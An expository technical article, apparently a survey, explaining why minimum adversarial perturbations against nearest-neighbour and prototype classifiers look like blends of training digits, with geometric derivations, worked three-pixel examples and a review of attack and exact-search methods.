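# Adversarial Attacks on Nearest-Neighbour and Prototype Classifiers, and What They Show About Decision Boundaries

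## Nearest-neighbour and prototype classifiers, and what an attack on them is

A nearest-neighbour classifier gives a new item, such as an image, the label of the stored examples most similar to it. A prototype classifier instead compares the item with a small set of learned reference points, called prototypes. As with neural networks, someone who knows how either classifier works can change an image slightly so that the classifier mislabels it. The changed image is called an adversarial example.

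The appearance of the changed image depends on the classifier. Saralajew, Holdijk and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness of Generalized Learning Vector Quantization Models against Adversarial Attacks*, attacked two prototype models and an ordinary neural network, all trained to read handwritten digits. Many of the images that fooled the prototype models looked like interpolations between the original digit and another, while those that fooled the network did not. Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, describe the finding similarly, as interpolation towards another class and not arbitrary noise. A blend is an adversarial example that visibly combines two or more classes. Why do nearest-neighbour and prototype classifiers fail on blends, when ordinary networks mostly fail on something closer to noise? And can we learn from blends where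 the real digits lie among all possible images?

Most of the evidence comes from MNIST, a collection of 60,000 handwritten digits for training and 10,000 for testing. Each image is a grid of 28 by 28 grey pixels, and each pixel is a number from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A digit is therefore a list of 784 numbers, or a point in a space of 784 dimensions. A few results use CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers*, note that prototype classifiers using pixel-space distances are not competitive on CIFAR-10, which partly explains why so much of this literature uses digits.

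### Two rules for labelling a point

The k-nearest-neighbour (k-NN) classifier stores every training example with its label. For a new input, it computes the distance to each stored example, finds the k closest, and returns the most common label among them. The distance is usually the straight-line distance, which for two images is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel differences. If k is 5 and the five closest digits are labelled 4, 9, 9, 4 and 9, the classifier returns 9. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers*, call this a majority vote. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification*, call it a plurality, which is more exact because with ten classes, two votes out of five can be enough to win.

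Training a k-NN classifier only involves storing the examples. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow call k-NN "lazy" in *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) because it does all its computation when it labels an input. The 1-NN classifier, where k is 1, takes no vote and gives the input the label of its closest stored example.

A prototype classifier has a set of prototypes w₁, w₂ and so on, each belonging to one class. For an input z it finds the closest prototype of each class and returns the class whose closest prototype is nearest:

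f(z) = the class y with the smallest value of min d(z, wᵢ), the minimum running over the prototypes wᵢ of class y.

If every training example is a prototype with its own label, the formula picks the label of the closest training example. This is the 1-NN rule, as Voráček and Hein note. So any fact about the shape of a 1-NN boundary that holds for an arbitrary set of stored points also holds for a prototype classifier. The k-NN classifier with a larger k needs separate treatment because it takes a vote among several neighbours.

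In practice, the two kinds of classifier differ in where their points come from. One of the 2019 models had 128 prototypes for each digit, so 1,280 points replaced the 60,000 training images. A prototype also does not have to be a real image. Saralajew and colleagues let their prototypes take pixel values below 0 or above 1, which no real image can have. (Forcing the values back into range lowered accuracy by less than 1%.) A blend of a test digit and a prototype is therefore not necessarily a blend of two real digits.

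Learning vector quantization (LVQ) is the main family of methods for finding good prototypes. Saralajew, Rees and colleagues (2018), in *Prototype-based Neural Network Layers*, trace it to work by Teuvo Kohonen in 1988 and describe k-NN as its predecessor. The version that matters most here is generalized LVQ, or GLVQ, which Sato and Yamada, in *Generalized Learning Vector Quantization*, introduced in 1995. It takes a training example x and finds two prototypes: w⁺, the closest one of the right class, and w⁻, the closest one of any wrong class. Write d⁺ and d⁻ for the squared distances from x to each. The method then computes the relative distance

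μ(x) = (d⁺ − d⁻) / (d⁺ + d⁻).

This number lies between −1 and +1. It is negative when the right-class prototype is closer, so that the classifier labels x correctly, and positive when the wrong-class prototype is closer. The loss for a set of prototypes is the sum of f(μ(x)) over all training examples, where f is an increasing function. Training lowers this loss by gradient descent, and each step moves w⁺ slightly towards x and w⁻ slightly away from it.

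The exact form of the fraction matters because it sets the relative strength of the pull on w⁺ and the push on w⁻. Suppose x is at distance 4 from w⁺ and 5 from w⁻. Then d⁺ is 16, d⁻ is 25, and μ is −9/41, or about −0.22. Differentiating μ gives a pull proportional to 25 × 4 = 100 and a push proportional to 16 × 5 = 80, so the pull is stronger. In an earlier method, LVQ2.1, the pull and push are proportional to the plain distances, 4 and 5, so the push is stronger. Sato and Yamada showed that prototypes drift away from the data in the long run under LVQ2.1 but settle under GLVQ. They also got better results with an S-shaped f, which gives the most weight to examples where μ is close to zero, meaning that x is almost equally far from both prototypes. The 2019 experiments used μ itself as the loss.

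Generalized tangent LVQ (GTLVQ), the second of the two models that produced blends in 2019, trains with the same loss function but replaces each prototype point with a flat 12-dimensional surface. The distance from an input to a prototype is then the distance to the closest point on that surface.

### Cells, walls and the decision boundary

A few dozen red and blue dots scattered on a sheet of paper divide it into polygons called Voronoi cells, one around each dot. A dot's cell is the region closer to it than to any other dot. Each side of a cell lies on the line halfway between two neighbouring dots, at right angles to the line that joins them.

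A 1-NN classifier gives every point in a cell the colour of that cell's dot. A wall between two red cells doesn't affect the classification, because the label is the same on both sides. The decision boundary consists of exactly those walls that separate cells with different labels, such as a red cell and a blue one. It runs across the sheet as a chain of straight pieces, with a kink wherever it passes from one pair of dots to the next.

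The geometry is essentially the same in 784 dimensions. The points equally far from two stored images a and b satisfy ‖z − a‖² = ‖z − b‖². The term ‖z‖² appears on both sides and cancels, leaving a linear equation in z, so the wall is flat, a piece of a 783-dimensional plane. A 1-NN classifier on MNIST has 60,000 cells, each with at most 59,999 walls, while a GLVQ model with one prototype per digit has ten cells.

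For larger k the relevant region is the order-k cell, the set of points that share the same k closest examples. There can be a great many of these cells, since 60,000 images allow about 36 trillion different sets of three. The walls are still flat, and crossing one replaces one of the k closest examples with another. *Adversarial Examples for k-Nearest Neighbor Classifiers Based on Higher-Order Voronoi Diagrams*, by Sitawarin, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, uses this fact to search from cell to cell. Suppose the three closest digits are 4, 4 and 9. Replacing a 4 with a different 4 leaves the label unchanged, but replacing it with a 9 changes the label to 9. The paper calls a cell adversarial if its vote differs from the true label, and an attack on a k-NN classifier moves the original input into such a cell.

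### What counts as an attack, and as a small one

For an input x and a classifier f, the minimum perturbation is the smallest change δ that alters the label:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to f(x + δ) ≠ f(x).

If the classifier already mislabels x, researchers set the size to zero. Definitions of an adversarial example differ slightly between papers. Yang and colleagues count any input with a different label and call the closest one optimal, whereas Saralajew and colleagues count only the closest. Neither definition depends on how a person would label the result, so an attacker can satisfy either one by turning a 4 completely into a 9, though hardly anyone would blame the classifier for answering 9. This rarely matters for faint noise, but it may matter for blends, because a blend contains real features of the other class.

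The bars in ‖δ‖ stand for a norm, a measure of the size of a change. Three are in common use:

- L0 counts the pixels that change.
- L2 is the straight-line distance between the old image and the new one.
- L-infinity is the largest change to any single pixel.

Which of two changes is smaller can depend on whether size is measured in the L0, L2 or L-infinity norm. Turning one black pixel white is a change of size 1 in all three. Brightening all 784 pixels by 0.1 is a change of size 784 in L0, 2.8 in L2 and 0.1 in L-infinity. In their MNIST evaluation, Saralajew and colleagues set limits of 12 pixels in L0, 1.5 in L2 and 0.3 in L-infinity. The single white pixel exceeds only the L-infinity limit, while the overall brightening exceeds the other two. A claim that a classifier is robust therefore means little unless it specifies the norm.

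Once a norm and a limit are set, robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier still labels correctly after the worst change within the limit. If a classifier gets 95 of 100 test digits right, and some change within the limit flips the label for 20 of those 95, its robust accuracy is 75%. A weak attack can miss a change that would flip the label, so a figure based on attacks alone (empirical robust accuracy) can be too high. Khan and colleagues recount that when Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein ran a stronger set of attacks on 49 published defences in 2020, robust accuracy came out below the published figure in all but one case, and by more than 30 percentage points in eight. A certified figure counts only inputs for which there is a proof that no change within the limit flips the label, so it can only be too low.

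Most of those defences were for neural networks, where the standard remedy is adversarial training. Each training step searches for changes to the training images, within a limit, that make the network perform as badly as possible, and then adjusts the network to label the changed images correctly. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, trained on half clean images and half attacked ones. Khan and colleagues still rate adversarial training as the most effective empirical defence, though it takes a lot of computation and does not guarantee protection against untried attacks.

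The usual assumption, which applies from here on, is the white-box setting, in which the attacker has full access to the classifier. For a neural network, that means its weights. For a k-NN or prototype classifier, it means the stored examples or prototypes, their labels, the distance, and k. Weaker attackers can also do damage. Papernot and colleagues trained substitute models on labels obtained by querying a classifier, and the substitutes agreed with the original on more than 80% of inputs, for k-NN as well as for networks. But there is no particular reason to expect an attack through a substitute to find the smallest change. The minimum perturbation depends on the classifier and the input, not on the attacker, and full knowledge gives the best chance of finding it.

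### Where the real images are

Almost every point in the 784-dimensional space looks like static. Real digits vary in far fewer ways. A writer can slant a 7, thicken it, stretch it or give it a crossbar, and each of these changes alters many pixels together. The data manifold is the low-dimensional, usually curved set near which natural inputs are assumed to lie. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) gives each class its own manifold and treats the data manifold as their union. The existence of a data manifold is a widely shared hypothesis, and nobody can write down the manifold of handwritten digits.

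The codimension is the dimension of the whole space minus the dimension of the manifold, so it counts the independent directions that lead off the manifold. Stutz and colleagues modelled handwritten characters using ten numbers to describe the variation within each class. If ten were the right figure for MNIST, whose images have 784 pixels, the codimension would be 774. An on-manifold change moves an image along the manifold, and an off-manifold change moves it away from the manifold. Removing the tail of a handwritten 8 is roughly on-manifold, since people do write such 8s, while speckling the background is off-manifold.

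The manifold differs from the linear span of the data, which is the smallest flat subspace that contains all the training examples. For example, a circle on a tabletop in a three-dimensional room has dimension 1, so its codimension in the room is 2. The span of the points on the circle is the tabletop, which has dimension 2. A point can leave the circle by moving across the tabletop, which keeps it within the span, or by rising above the tabletop, which takes it out of the span as well. An image can also leave the manifold in either way. In EMNIST, a larger collection of handwritten characters, certain background pixels have the same value in every image, and Stutz and colleagues use changes to these pixels as the plainest case of an attack that leaves the manifold. If those pixels are always black, changing any one of them also takes the image out of the span.

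A blend of two digits can lie off the manifold of digit images. An even mixture of a 3 and a 7 can stay within the span of the digits and still be something nobody would write, just as the midpoint between two points on the circle lies on the tabletop but not on the circle. Saralajew and colleagues read their blends as closer to on-manifold images than to off-manifold ones, and took this as a sign that the prototype models require changes that make sense. Their reading is natural, since blends, unlike speckle, contain recognisable strokes.

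## Why the smallest successful change mixes training images of different classes

A nearest-neighbour or prototype classifier decides by comparing distances, so an attacker has to move the input towards a stored image of another class and away from the stored images of the right class. If the classifier and the attacker both measure distance in L2, the smallest change that does this has an exact formula that mixes stored images, so the strokes in the resulting blend come from those images.

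### One wall between two prototypes

Take an input z that the classifier labels correctly, and suppose for now that there are only two prototypes, wᵢ of the right class and wⱼ of a wrong one. A change δ reaches the decision boundary once the new image is as close to wⱼ as to wᵢ:

‖z + δ − wⱼ‖² ≤ ‖z + δ − wᵢ‖².

Multiplying out cancels the squared term, as before, and leaves

⟨δ, wⱼ − wᵢ⟩ ≥ c, where c = (‖z − wⱼ‖² − ‖z − wᵢ‖²) / 2.

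The angle brackets denote the inner product, which is calculated by multiplying the two images pixel by pixel and adding up the results. The number c is positive because z starts out closer to wᵢ. When the two sides are equal, the condition describes the flat boundary halfway between the prototypes. The boundary's normal, the direction at right angles to it, is wⱼ − wᵢ.

The shortest way from a point to a flat wall is along the normal. So the smallest change is a multiple of wⱼ − wᵢ:

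δ = t (wⱼ − wᵢ), with t = c / ‖wⱼ − wᵢ‖²,

and its length is

(‖z − wⱼ‖² − ‖z − wᵢ‖²) / (2‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖).

Voráček and Hein obtain the same distance from Hölder's inequality, which has the advantage of covering other norms as well.

The attacked image is z + t wⱼ − t wᵢ, so the attacker adds a faint copy of the wrong-class prototype and subtracts an equally faint copy of the right-class one. Strokes that the two prototypes share cancel out. If wᵢ is a 4 and wⱼ is a 9 with the same stem, the change mostly adds the line that closes the top of the 4.

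The copies are fainter when z starts closer to the decision boundary. An input at wᵢ needs t = 1/2, which moves it to (wᵢ + wⱼ)/2, an equal mixture of the two prototypes. An input a quarter of the way from wᵢ to wⱼ needs only t = 1/4, while one on the side of wᵢ away from wⱼ needs t > 1/2.

Images with three pixels are enough to check the formula by hand. Let the right-class prototype be w₁ = (1, 0, 0), the wrong-class prototype be w₂ = (0, 1, 0), and the input be z = (0.9, 0.2, 0). The squared distances from z are 0.05 to w₁ and 1.45 to w₂, so c is 0.7. The difference w₂ − w₁ is (−1, 1, 0), whose squared length is 2, so t is 0.35. The smallest change is therefore (−0.35, 0.35, 0), with length 0.495. Adding it to z gives (0.55, 0.55, 0), which is equally far from both prototypes.

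The smallest successful change leaves the third pixel as it was. Brightening that pixel to 0.3 would add 0.09 to both squared distances, making the change larger without bringing the image closer to the decision boundary. The same is true of any pixel that has the same value in both prototypes.

Moving an input straight towards a wrong-class image can take a larger change than necessary, because it also erases the input's own peculiarities. The smallest change keeps them and alters the input only along the difference between two stored images. Wang and colleagues show this, correcting an earlier paper by Chawin Sitawarin and David Wagner that had called the straight route the best one. If z has an unusual third pixel, so that z = (0.9, 0.2, 0.6), the smallest change is still (−0.35, 0.35, 0), with length 0.495. The line towards w₂ also dims the third pixel, and has length 0.554 when it reaches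 the decision boundary. With more prototypes, the straight route can be worse by any factor. For each of 100 MNIST digits, Wang and colleagues tried straight lines towards ten nearby wrong-class images and kept the best. The resulting changes averaged 1.755, against a true minimum of 1.491 for the 1-NN classifier.

Something similar holds for GTLVQ, in which each prototype is a flat surface. Let x be the attacked image, and let pᵢ and pⱼ be the points closest to x on the right-class and wrong-class surfaces. The boundary is curved, but its normal at x is still pⱼ − pᵢ, so the smallest change is again a multiple of the difference between two images. In GTLVQ, though, these two images vary with the input.

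### Many prototypes

A real classifier has many prototypes of the right class, and the attacked image has to be at least as close to wⱼ as to every one of them. That gives one inequality per right-class prototype:

⟨δ, wⱼ − wᵢ⟩ ≥ cᵢ for every wᵢ of the right class.

Other wrong-class prototypes are left out because the attack still produces a wrong label if one of them is closer than wⱼ.

To find the shortest δ that satisfies all the inequalities, attach a weight λᵢ ≥ 0 to each and form the Lagrangian

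½‖δ‖² − Σ λᵢ (⟨δ, wⱼ − wᵢ⟩ − cᵢ).

Setting its derivative with respect to δ to zero gives

δ = Σ λᵢ (wⱼ − wᵢ).

This is one of the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, the standard tests for an optimum under inequality constraints. Another KKT condition requires λᵢ to be zero unless the attacked image lies exactly on the boundary between wⱼ and wᵢ.

The equation for δ can be read as a balance of forces. In this picture, a bead is tied to z by an elastic thread and confined to the region where wⱼ beats every right-class prototype. The thread pulls the bead towards z until the walls it touches push back equally hard. Wall i pushes at right angles to its surface, along wⱼ − wᵢ. The weight λᵢ is the strength of that push, and it cannot be negative because a wall cannot pull.

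Writing Λ for the sum of the weights, the equation becomes

δ = Λ × (wⱼ − a weighted average of right-class prototypes).

So the attacker adds one wrong-class image and removes an average of right-class images, in equal amounts.

Suppose the three-pixel example has a second prototype of the right class, w₃ = (1, 1, 0). The earlier attacked image, (0.55, 0.55, 0), no longer succeeds because it is closer to w₃ than to w₂. A successful change must now satisfy two inequalities. The one for w₃ requires the first pixel to fall by at least 0.4, and the one for w₁ requires the second pixel to rise by at least 0.7 relative to the first. The shortest change that meets both is (−0.4, 0.3, 0), which has length 0.5. It produces the image (0.5, 0.5, 0), which is equally far from all three prototypes. The weights are 0.3 for w₁ and 0.1 for w₃, so the change is 0.4 w₂ − 0.3 w₁ − 0.1 w₃.

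For a 1-NN classifier on MNIST, the removed average typically combines dozens of digits. Wang and colleagues found that, across 100 such problems, an average of about 50 of the several thousand weights were above zero. The added digit should therefore look sharp, since it is a single training image, and the removed average should look blurred.

Learned prototypes are fewer and further apart than training images, and the boundary between one pair of them often determines the smallest successful change. When it does, the two-image account fully explains that change. Voráček and Hein could determine the smallest L2 change from one pair of prototypes for 33% of correctly classified MNIST digits in a model with 4,000 prototypes. The share was 73% in a GLVQ model with 1,280 prototypes trained on CIFAR-10.

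### Votes among k neighbours

The argument needs only a small extension for k-NN. Within an order-k cell, every point has the same k nearest neighbours, and crossing a wall of the cell replaces one neighbour, b, with another, a. Sitawarin and colleagues observe that every such wall lies in the set of points equally far from a and b, so its normal is a − b. If replacing a 4 with a 9 is enough to change the predicted class, and no other wall blocks the direct path, the smallest successful change adds some of that 9 and removes some of that 4.

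If the attack needs several swaps, or several walls meet at the best point, the change is a sum of such differences. Yang and colleagues describe an order-k cell by k(n − k) inequalities for n stored examples, each comparing an example inside the neighbour set with one outside. With k = 3 on MNIST that makes 179,991 inequalities. Every one has the same form as the inequality for two prototypes, so the KKT argument carries over:

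δ = Σ λ (a − b), with each a in the new neighbour set and each b outside it.

With only two classes, Wang and colleagues note that bringing two wrong-class examples closer than every right-class example except one is enough to change a 3-NN classifier's label. Every difference in the sum then runs from a right-class example to a wrong-class one. For any odd k, the attacker has to bring in (k + 1)/2 wrong-class examples, which is five when k is 9. The added part of the change can therefore also be an average of several examples, and a change made against a large k should look less like any particular training digit.

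### When a third class enters

The simplest case involves two classes, because an attacker who wants any wrong label only needs one wrong class to rank above the right one. For a prototype classifier, the sum of differences then contains prototypes from the right class and a single prototype from a wrong class, however many classes there are.

The smallest successful change can mix more than two classes if the attacker wants a particular label. The target prototype must then be closer to the changed image than the prototypes of every other class, and third classes can enter the sum wherever their cells meet the target's. Suppose that w₃ = (1, 1, 0) in the three-pixel example belongs to a third class. The smallest change that gives any wrong label now brightens the second pixel by 0.3, which takes z to the wall between w₁ and w₃ and mixes two classes. An attacker who wants the label of w₂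 must bring the image closer to w₂ than to both w₁ and w₃. The change needed is the same as before, 0.4 w₂ − 0.3 w₁ − 0.1 w₃, but it now mixes three classes, and its length is 0.5, compared with 0.3 for the change to any wrong label.

Under plurality voting, the smallest successful change can mix in additional classes even when the attack has no target class. Suppose the five nearest digits are 4, 4, 4, 9 and 9, so the classifier answers 4. Replacing one 4 with a 9 would change the answer to 9, and so would replacing two 4s with a 7 and a 1, because the 9s would then have two votes and every other class one. If a 7 and a 1 lie just outside the neighbour set and the next 9 is far away, the second option may need a smaller change to the image. The classifier would then answer 9 even though the attacker had added parts of a 7 and a 1 and nothing from another 9.

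### Directions that make no difference

All these cases have a consequence that does not need the KKT conditions. Whether an image x is closer to a stored example a or to b depends only on

‖x − a‖² − ‖x − b‖² = 2⟨x, b − a⟩ + ‖a‖² − ‖b‖².

We can split a successful change into two parts, δ = u + v, where u lies in the span of the differences between stored examples and v is at right angles to all of those differences. Adding v changes none of the inner products, and therefore none of the comparisons, so it cannot affect the label and the attacker can drop it. By Pythagoras, ‖δ‖² = ‖u‖² + ‖v‖², so dropping v makes the change shorter unless v was already zero.

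When pixel values are unbounded, any L2-minimal change lies in the span of the differences between stored examples. If a background pixel has the same value in every stored image, such a change leaves it unaltered. This holds for any k and any voting rule, as long as the classifier uses L2 distances and its output depends only on which examples are closest.

How much the result rules out depends on the number of stored examples. A GLVQ model with one prototype per digit has only ten prototypes, so every smallest change lies in the span of their differences, which has at most nine of the space's 784 dimensions. With 60,000 training images, the span can include nearly every direction in which the pixels vary, in which case the result rules out very little. Even speckle could lie in the span if it is confined to the pixels that digits use, because a sum of enough digits with freely chosen positive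 and negative weights can produce almost any pattern there.

The KKT conditions remove that freedom. For 1-NN, the change must be a positive multiple of one wrong-class image minus an average of right-class images. Such a difference looks like strokes unless the two images are nearly the same. That can happen: a badly written 4 may sit in the training set beside an almost identical 9. The difference is then a few scattered pixels, and a change built from it need not look like a blend at all. So the algebra guarantees a mixture of stored images, and whether a person can see the mixture depends on how different those images are. (Whether a visible blend also lies near the data manifold is a separate matter.)

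### Other norms

So far the attacker has measured the change in L2. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) describes how the norm shapes attacks in general. Under L-infinity, changes are small and affect every pixel. Under L1, which adds up the sizes of the pixel changes, they are sparse and may affect only one pixel. Both effects make the change look less like a mix of training images, even if the decision boundaries stay the same.

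Under L-infinity, once one pixel has moved by ε, all the others can move by ε for free. To reach a single wall, the attacker therefore moves every pixel by the same amount in whichever direction helps:

δ = ε × sign(wⱼ − wᵢ), with ε = c / ‖wⱼ − wᵢ‖₁,

where the norm in the denominator is L1. The change keeps the signs of the difference between the prototypes and loses its shading. A pixel where the prototypes differ by 0.01 moves as far as one where they differ by 1.

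To see the effect, replace the wrong-class prototype in the two-prototype example with w₂ = (0, 1, 0.1), which differs slightly from w₁ in the third pixel. The smallest change for z = (0.9, 0.2, 0) is then:

| Norm | Smallest change | Size |
|---|---|---|
| L2 | (−0.351, 0.351, 0.035) | 0.497 |
| L-infinity | (−0.336, 0.336, 0.336) | 0.336 |
| L0 | (−0.705, 0, 0) or (0, 0.705, 0) | 1 pixel |

The smallest L2 change moves each pixel in proportion to the difference between the prototypes, so the third pixel moves a tenth as far as the others. Under L-infinity, it moves as far as the others. On a real digit, slight differences in the background would then show up as strongly as the main strokes, and the result could look much more like noise.

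The span result also fails under the L-infinity norm. If the prototypes have the same value at a pixel, an attacker can alter that pixel by up to ε without making the change larger. There are then many smallest changes, and some contain patterns unrelated to the stored images. With several walls, the useful part of the change follows the signs of the whole weighted sum of differences, so some trace of the mixture remains.

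### Limits on pixel values

Pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, and this matters even in L2 because the formula for δ may subtract ink where the input has none. Suppose w₁ = (1, 0, 1), w₂ = (0, 1, 0) and z = (0.9, 0.2, 0), so that the input lacks a stroke that its own prototype, w₁, has. The unrestricted minimum is about (−0.067, 0.067, −0.067), which would make the third pixel negative. With the limits, that pixel stays at 0 and the other two must change more. The smallest change becomes (−0.1, 0.1, 0), and its length rises from 0.115 to 0.141.

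For a single wall, the method in general is to increase t steadily and stop changing each pixel when it reaches 0 or 1. No closed formula gives the final t, but *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) notes that finding it is an easy convex problem in one unknown. The pixel limits can only lengthen the minimum change. For one MNIST model with 4,000 prototypes, Voráček and Hein found that including these limits raised the average lower bound on the L2 minimum from 1.86 to 1.96, close to the exact average of 1.99.

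The limits also mean that the span result no longer holds exactly. In the last example the only difference between prototypes is (−1, 1, −1), and (−0.1, 0.1, 0) is not a multiple of it. The KKT conditions add a correction to the sum of differences, but only at pixels that have reached 0 or 1. A pixel with the same value in every stored image still does not change. So in L2 the attacked image remains a mixture, with some of its pixels cut off at black or white.

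Under L0 the limits on pixel values matter much more. Without them, one pixel is always enough to cross a single wall, because the attacker can make it as bright or as dark as necessary. The limits cap how much each pixel can contribute towards c. If wⱼ is brighter than wᵢ at a pixel, this cap is the difference between the prototypes there times the amount the pixel can increase before it reaches 1. If wⱼ is darker, it is the size of the difference times the amount the pixel can decrease before it reaches 0. The condition for crossing one wall is linear apart from a constant, and *FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) describes the best strategy for any function of this kind, which is to rank the pixels by the most each can contribute and change them in that order, starting with the largest. The paper uses this rule to bound the behaviour of neural networks, but for one wall between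 two prototypes the rule gives the exact answer.

If a digit is at distance 6 from the right-class prototype and 8 from the wrong-class one, c is (64 − 36)/2 = 14. If all the prototype values lie between 0 and 1, no pixel can contribute more than 1, so the attacker has to change at least 14 pixels. The best pixels to change are dark ones inside the other digit's strokes and bright ones outside them. The attacked image would therefore contain fragments of the other digit at full strength, whereas an L2 attack would leave a faint but complete copy. When several boundaries matter at once, ranking the pixels is no longer enough, because one set of pixels has to satisfy all the inequalities. An exhaustive search over sets of five pixels in a 28 by 28 image would have to cover about 2.4 trillion sets.

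## How the smallest change is found and how robustness is certified

The smallest change has a simple formula once the attacker knows which stored examples determine it, but finding those examples is hard. A 1-NN classifier on MNIST gives an attacker about 54,000 wrong-class cells to aim for, and with k = 5 there are about 6 × 10²¹ possible sets of neighbours.

A successful attack gives an upper bound on the size of the smallest change that alters the classifier's prediction, a certificate gives a lower bound, and an exact method computes the size itself.

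### Why a hard vote gives no gradient

Most attacks on neural networks follow a gradient. A network computes a score for each class, and the scores vary smoothly with the pixels. The attacker calculates which small adjustment lowers the correct class's score the most, makes it, and repeats.

Gradient-based attacks fail against a k-NN classifier because its vote does not vary smoothly. Suppose the five nearest digits are 4, 4, 4, 9 and 9. Dimming one pixel by 0.001 almost certainly leaves the same five digits nearest, so the vote is still three to two. The gradient of the vote is zero everywhere inside an order-k cell, the region where the same k training points are nearest, and undefined at a wall where the vote jumps. An attacker inside a cell therefore cannot use the gradient to find the closest wall.

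Papernot and colleagues avoided this problem in 2016 by attacking a smooth substitute for the 1-NN classifier, which uses a soft minimum instead of picking the single closest example. The substitute gives each stored example xᵢ a weight of e^(−‖x − xᵢ‖²), which falls with distance from the input x, and scores each class by its share of the total weight. In the earlier three-pixel example, the squared distances of 0.05 and 1.45 to the two prototypes give weights of 0.95 and 0.23, so the right class scores 0.80 and the wrong one 0.20.

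Differentiating the right-class score shows that it falls fastest in the direction

(weighted average of wrong-class examples) − (weighted average of right-class examples),

where the closest examples count most. So the gradient already points towards a blend. But Papernot and colleagues then applied the fast gradient sign method, which keeps only the sign of the gradient at each pixel and moves every pixel by the same amount, 0.25 in their comparison across types of model. That removes the shading. It also fixes the size of the change in advance instead of looking for the smallest one.

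Later tests gave different results for how close the substitute comes to the minimum. Wang and colleagues tuned a version of it so that it fooled a 1-NN classifier on all 100 MNIST digits tested. Its average L2 change was 1.616, 8% above the true minimum of 1.491. Yang and colleagues measured changes in L-infinity on the digits 1 and 7, with each image compressed to 25 numbers. Their substitute attack needed an average change of 0.262, nearly four times the exact minimum of 0.070.

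How closely the substitute resembles the real classifier depends on the scale of the distances. On raw MNIST images, an example at distance 6 gets e²⁸ (more than a trillion) times the weight of one at distance 8, so the substitute changes almost as abruptly as the real classifier. When all the distances are small, farther examples count nearly as much as closer ones, and the substitute stops resembling the classifier.

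Two later methods use smoother substitutes for the vote when k is larger. Li, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *AdvKNN*, trained a small network to imitate each class's share of the vote, and Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *ASK*, replaced the vote with a smooth function of the input's similarity to nearby examples of each class. Both groups mainly attacked classifiers that compare network features instead of pixels.

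### Moving towards another class

The mean attack uses no gradients. Sitawarin and Wagner used it as a baseline in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors* (2019). The attack finds the wrong class whose average image m is closest to the input z, then moves z in a straight line towards m, to (1 − c)z + cm. A binary search looks for the smallest c that changes the label. On MNIST, the attack cut the accuracy of a k-NN classifier from 95.7% to 5.9%, but the successful changes had an average L2 size of 8.61. Sitawarin and Wagner noted that the attack made images look more like the target class to humans.

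Their main attack chooses several training images, later called guide samples, that are close to z and belong to one wrong class. It then tries to bring them all within a radius η of the changed image. The radius approximates the distance to the k-th neighbour, so an example inside it gets a vote. A sigmoid, a smooth step from 0 to 1, replaces the sharp edge of the radius to provide a gradient. This attack reduced the classifier's accuracy to 9.9% with an average change of 6.57.

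The attack is weak because all its guide samples come from the wrong class, so each step pulls the image towards wrong-class digits and no term pushes it away from right-class ones. As on the straight-line route, the input's own peculiarities fade along with the strokes that affect its classification. The attack also keeps the same η and guide samples throughout, although the image's neighbours change as it moves.

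Sitawarin and Wagner (2020), in *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models*, corrected both faults. The new attack minimises

Σ max{sᵢ(‖gᵢ − (z + δ)‖² − η²) + Δ, 0} + c‖δ‖²,

where gᵢ is a guide sample and sᵢ is +1 if it belongs to the wrong class and −1 if it belongs to the right one. Half the guide samples now come from each. A wrong-class sample adds to the sum until it is inside the radius, and a right-class sample adds to it until it is outside. The tiny constant Δ prevents ties, and the last term penalises large changes, with a binary search to set c.

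In the main experiment, the attack updated η and the guide samples every 20 steps. It ran once from the original image and once from each of three nearby wrong-class images, which made it less likely to get stuck.

Each term that is still above zero pulls the image towards a wrong-class sample or pushes it away from a right-class one. When equal numbers of each kind are above zero, the image cancels out of the gradient, leaving a sum of wrong-class digits minus a sum of right-class digits. This has the same form as the exact smallest change, but the attack still doesn't guarantee that the change it finds is the smallest.

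### Solving for the exact minimum

For the 1-NN classifier, an attacker can find the exact smallest change that causes an error by finding the point closest to the input in each wrong-class example's cell, then keeping the closest of these points. Each search is a convex quadratic program, because the squared length of the change is quadratic and the walls of the cell are linear inequalities. Such problems have no local minima that are not also global, and standard software solves them reliably. If the attacker measures the change in L1 or L-infinity, the searches become linear programs.

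Done naively, this is very slow. Wang and colleagues report that a commercial solver took 20 seconds for one program with data of about this size, so 54,000 programs would take over 12 days for a single digit. They used two shortcuts:

- Because nearly all the weights λᵢ in the solution are zero, their solver starts with every weight at zero and adjusts one at a time, always choosing the one that promises the most improvement.
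- Most cells are too far away to matter. Once the solver has found a change that works, it can discard any wrong-class cell that lies behind a wall further away than the length of that change.

Starting with the closest wrong-class examples makes the second shortcut more effective, because a short change turns up early. On average, only 2.5 programs per digit were left to solve, and 100 digits took about three minutes. Solving only the program for the closest wrong-class example gave good results, with an average change of 1.530. Trying the ten closest reduced the average to 1.491, which matches the exact answer to three decimal places.

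The method does not extend well to larger k because the number of cells grows roughly as n^k for n stored examples. Yang and colleagues therefore search only the cells that contain the 50 closest wrong-class training examples, which can miss a nearby cell that contains no training example. Wang and colleagues instead choose a group of (k + 1)/2 wrong-class examples and solve for the smallest change that brings the input closer to every example in the group than to any right-class example. They then drop this requirement for (k − 1)/2 right-class examples, which can stay among the k neighbours without outvoting the group, and solve again. Both methods give valid attacks for k > 1, but the changes may be larger than necessary.

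### Searching outward from the input

In 2021, Sitawarin and colleagues proposed GeoAdEx, an algorithm that searches outward from the input. It keeps a list of walls sorted by distance from the input, starting with the walls of the order-k cell that contains the input. At each step it takes the closest wall off the list, enters the cell behind it, and adds that cell's walls to the list. It stops when the closest wall leads into a cell with the wrong label.

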